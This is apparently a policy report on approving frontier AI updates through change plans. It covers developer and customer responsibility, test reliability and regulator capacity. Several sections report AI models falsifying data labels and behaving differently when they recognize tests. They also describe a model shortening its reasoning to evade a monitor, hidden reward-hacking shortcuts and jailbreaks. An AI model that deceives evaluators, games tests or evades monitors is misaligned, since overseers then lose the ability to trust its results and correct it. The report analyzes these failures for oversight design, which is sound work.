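When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model and shut it down. The developer should therefore be responsible for the model's general behavior, including any misalignment outside the customer's task. The customer knows what the model is for, so it should be responsible for the quality of its data and for how well the model does that job. A bank that fine-tunes a model to summarize loan files can check the summaries, but it has no reason to test the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as whether AI should rule over humans.

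The developer can automate these tests, but errors will add up. If customers made 1,000 copies exactly at one of the plan's limits, about 25 would pass by chance. The developer should therefore keep its filters outside the copies, where fine-tuning can't weaken them, and continue to monitor the copies in use.

Responsibility for scaffolding is harder to assign, because a customer can build it on its own computers. The developer sees the requests but often not the tools that act on the answers. The developer can take responsibility for the model's abilities by testing with strong scaffolding before release and leaving a margin below the ceiling. The customer should be responsible for the permissions it gives its agent. If the customer connects the model to a payment system in a way the permitted settings don't allow, the developer shouldn't be liable for misuse it couldn't detect.

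EU law already divides responsibility in a similar way for high-risk systems. When a company becomes the provider of a system by substantially modifying it, the original provider must, where relevant, tell that company about known limitations and ways the system can fail. The Future Society suggests that fine-tuning or adding tools could shift some responsibility for managing risk to the company that makes the change.

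Sharing responsibility for a fine-tuned copy between the developer and the customer is safer than transferring all of it to the customer. If the customer took on all of it, the developer would have little reason to make its fine-tuning service safe, and a small customer could not run the hazardous-task tests or pay for serious harm. If the developer kept all of it, the customer could ignore the conditions of use and leave the developer liable. The plan should therefore specify which tests each must run, and require the developer to suspend a copy when neither can show that it passed.

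## Can tests and regulators support such a plan?

When a regulator approves a plan in advance, it makes its main decision before a new version exists, and a test result then determines whether that version reaches users. The test matters more than it does in an ordinary application, because no official examines the finished version and considers whether the result makes sense.

### Known diagnoses and unknown harms

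The maker of the patient monitor tests its software on records where clinicians have already established each patient's condition. It can count the events the software missed, and a few hundred events are enough for a useful answer. The patients' hearts also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing the software.

Tests for serious harm from a frontier model rarely have these advantages, partly because the harm may be rare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol (36 of 100). This was a large improvement, but Apollo needed a large test to reliably detect the remaining cases. With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had a 60% chance of seeing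 no false labels. It would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Other harms are deliberate. Unlike a disease on a medical scan, an attacker searches for inputs that the software will mishandle, such as a prompt that gets past a filter. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. A high score against last year's attacks would not have ruled out that jailbreak.

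Some harms are also unknown when the developer writes the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test that could have stopped the release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

### Scores depend on the tester's effort

A test of a model's abilities shows only what the model did with the prompts and tools the tester gave it. For example, the programmer Simon Willison noted that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffolding (at a cost of $19,000) but 62.7% with the benchmark's default scaffolding (at $26,000). OpenAI's version kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work.

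A gap of 37 points far exceeds the sampling error in most of this report's examples. If the same ratio held for the hazardous tasks in the hypothetical plan, a developer with ordinary scaffolding could record 19% when a more skilled attacker could reach the 30% ceiling.

The best method also differs between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell tests from real conversations, and found that questions chosen to work well on one model could do little better than chance on another. This is a problem for change plans because FDA wants test methods fixed in advance, so that a maker can't choose a favorable one after seeing the results. A prompt that best revealed the old model's abilities may miss some of its successor's, so a dangerous new version could pass.

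One option is to use the same search procedure for every model instead of the same prompt. For each model, Li and colleagues tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a small part of their data, kept the best combination, and confirmed on other transcripts that this approach worked. A plan could similarly require the developer to try a set number of prompts and agent designs on every version and report the highest score. The search would take more work than a single test, and an attacker might still search more extensively.

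### How quickly benchmarks wear out

ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and in September OpenAI reported a near-perfect score on it. The same day, OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

Once a model scores 100% on a test of dangerous ability, the test can't show whether the next version is slightly or vastly more capable. A plan that relied on ExploitBench would have needed a replacement test within months. ExploitGym, a harder security test, could still show improvement, since GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

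Safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. A developer can keep such a test to detect sudden declines, but passing it is weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

Replacing a test makes it harder to compare versions of a model. OpenAI warned that scores from earlier system cards were generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, datasets and graders change. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September, it also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated tests. A change plan would need to require the same for the authorized model whenever a test changed, so the developer would have to keep that model usable for as long as the plan lasted.

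Even a good benchmark can produce wrong scores if it is set up incorrectly. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. Under a plan, an error like this could lead a developer to release a version that should have failed the test.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is also misleading if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. Li and colleagues had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use; 413 were from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

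These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when researchers ask it directly. A model with that ability might not think about being tested, or act on it, when nobody asks. But Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra brought up being tested in its own reasoning in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, its rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

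In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being tested than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes course. That extrapolates a long way from two models, but a change plan would become unreliable well before models recognized every test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, the developer will measure a rate of 5%. If the next version misbehaves in 15% of real cases but recognizes 80% of its tests, the developer will measure 3%, and the worse model will look like an improvement.

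A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it may break rules when it knows that nothing real is at stake. OpenAI raised this possibility about some of GPT-6 Astra's results. But it added that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits. A regulator therefore can't safely ignore bad behavior in a test just because the model called the test fake.

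Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. Anthropic's own measure of how often the model mentioned being tested had also improved, but the company cautioned that Opus 4.6 could often recognize tests without saying so, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

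Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. A plan that relied on this method would have to give outside testers access to the model's internals.

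### When a change damages the measuring instrument

Developers read a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted and whether it took a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A developer who penalizes shortcuts during training could accidentally apply the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning.

Before this training, the model took shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentioned 20 of them. Afterwards, it takes shortcuts in 32 and mentions 10. The penalty has discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, but not from taking them. If the plan counted only mentions, the developer would record a 50% drop in shortcuts and release a model that takes them slightly more often.

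In FDA's ventilator example, the maker used a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, which anyone could see by comparing the two documents. With the misplaced penalty, the written test stays the same, but the training changes what its results mean. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed the protocol would therefore find nothing wrong.

The developer could see the damage only with a second measure that does not depend on what the model writes. A plan could require such a measure for every version, for example by planting shortcuts that leave a trace in the model's files when the model uses them. It could also require prior approval for any training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself.

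Written reasoning can become less useful without such an accident. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. In one evaluation, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection.

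Monitors that saw only the model's actions caught more misbehavior from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, they did so because the newer model hid confidential figures clumsily, so the better score did not show better intentions. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. A change plan could make such a limit an acceptance criterion by requiring a fixed monitor to catch a set share of planted misbehavior in every new version.

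### Who can check the results?

FDA's reviewers don't see the test results for a change made under a PCCP, but its inspectors can. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets them enter a device factory, and they can examine the quality records where the maker keeps those results. FDA schedules inspections by risk, so years can pass between visits, but a maker still has to assume that an inspector may eventually read the results.

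The NRC's oversight is much closer. Its resident inspectors work full-time at nuclear plants, and 10 CFR 50.70 requires licensees to give them office space and immediate access. The NRC has long stationed at least two at each site, for a total of more than 100 across the country. They can watch equipment being installed and question the engineers who approved it. Even so, NRC inspectors missed weaknesses in San Onofre's 50.59 evaluation, so inspectors need expertise as well as access.

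No regulator has resident inspectors at a frontier AI developer. The table compares what exists.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can examine | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Visiting inspectors | The factory and its quality records | Warning letters, seizure, injunction, prosecution |
| NRC reactor rules | Resident and visiting inspectors | The plant, its staff and its records | Fines, and orders that can shut a reactor |
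| EU rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office | Documents and, under Article 92 of the AI Act, the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| UK and US testing institutes | Government researchers | Mainly what the developer agrees to provide | Neither can block a release by itself |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Not specified in public | None, since the accord is voluntary |

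The US testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently begun giving informal reports to a White House office at the administration's request, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If an approval depended on the center's tests, developers and the public would need to know whether political officials could influence the results.

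Outside testers also have little time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Because Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to compare the new model's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak that the UK institute found, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. In both cases, the outside testers examined something slightly different from what the public received.

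The accord that six companies accepted in December 2026 could add auditors to the groups that check AI models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists commitments to auditors, safety teams and minimum standards, along with two others. Each company must announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that called it "nonbinding".

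An auditor could still be useful under a change plan without judging whether a model is safe. It could confirm that the developer ran every test in the protocol on the version it later released, and reported the failures. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, which has long created conflicts of interest, but the law sets standards for those auditors and penalties for violating them. AI auditors would need similar standards and penalties.

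### Would companies be approving themselves?

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer about GPT-5.5, objected to "a private company grading its own homework" and argued that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. OpenAI answered that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Hashim accepted that this might be true and that account monitoring gave extra protection, but he objected that the public had only the company's word for it.

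A plan approved in advance would partly answer this complaint, because the regulator would agree to the tests and limits and the company couldn't choose them after seeing the results. FDA relied on this distinction when it refused Harrison.ai's broader request and pointed to PCCPs. But the company would still run the tests, and frontier results need more interpretation than a count of missed diagnoses. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores as similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz read the same scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

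Developers do publish bad news about their models, but this is only weak evidence of how they would report test results under a change plan. OpenAI disclosed several declines in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz gave it credit for some of its candor, but these disclosures did not automatically stop a release. Under a change plan, one failed test could cost a company weeks of sales, which would give it a reason to be less open.

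### Would reviewing every update cause harmful delay?

Others worry more about slow regulators. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that full procedures for every adjustment would halt deployment, and the Future Society wants lighter treatment for minor updates. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that developers change weights almost weekly. He proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. Private certifiers could hire faster than an agency, but Hashim's objection would apply to them too if they competed for customers by being lenient.

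The number of updates is a problem for testers. Between 7 and 30 October 2026, OpenAI published four safety documents for new or updated models, the last of them the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences. Apollo spent three days on GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a single team would have spent 12 of those 24 days on one company's products.

Whether a regulator could keep up with these reviews depends on its staff. The Future Society counted about 87 updates that could increase systemic risk, released by five developers over 16 months. If each took a team three working weeks to review, about four teams could have handled them all. Releases have since become more frequent and tend to arrive together, and a regulator would need separate specialists in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Even an agency with several times that many teams would be small compared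 with FDA or the NRC, though it would compete with the developers for the same experts.

The delays so far have been short. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company began with a limited preview on 26 June at the US government's request. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. That was one important model with the government's full attention, so it is weak evidence of how long the tenth minor update in a queue would wait.

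Delay does the most harm when the update is a repair. OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, and a rule requiring permission first would have left hundreds of millions of people with the faulty version. The drug rules already let a maker add a warning at once, and the hypothetical plan likewise lets a developer tighten safeguards without waiting.

But the change to GPT-5.5 that the UK institute could not verify was meant to fix a jailbreak. OpenAI had good reason to make the fix quickly, and Hashim was right to want outside confirmation that it worked. A regulator could satisfy both by allowing the repair immediately and requiring an outside test within a fixed number of days. The institute's experts found the original jailbreak in six hours, so a first attempt to break the repaired version need not take months.
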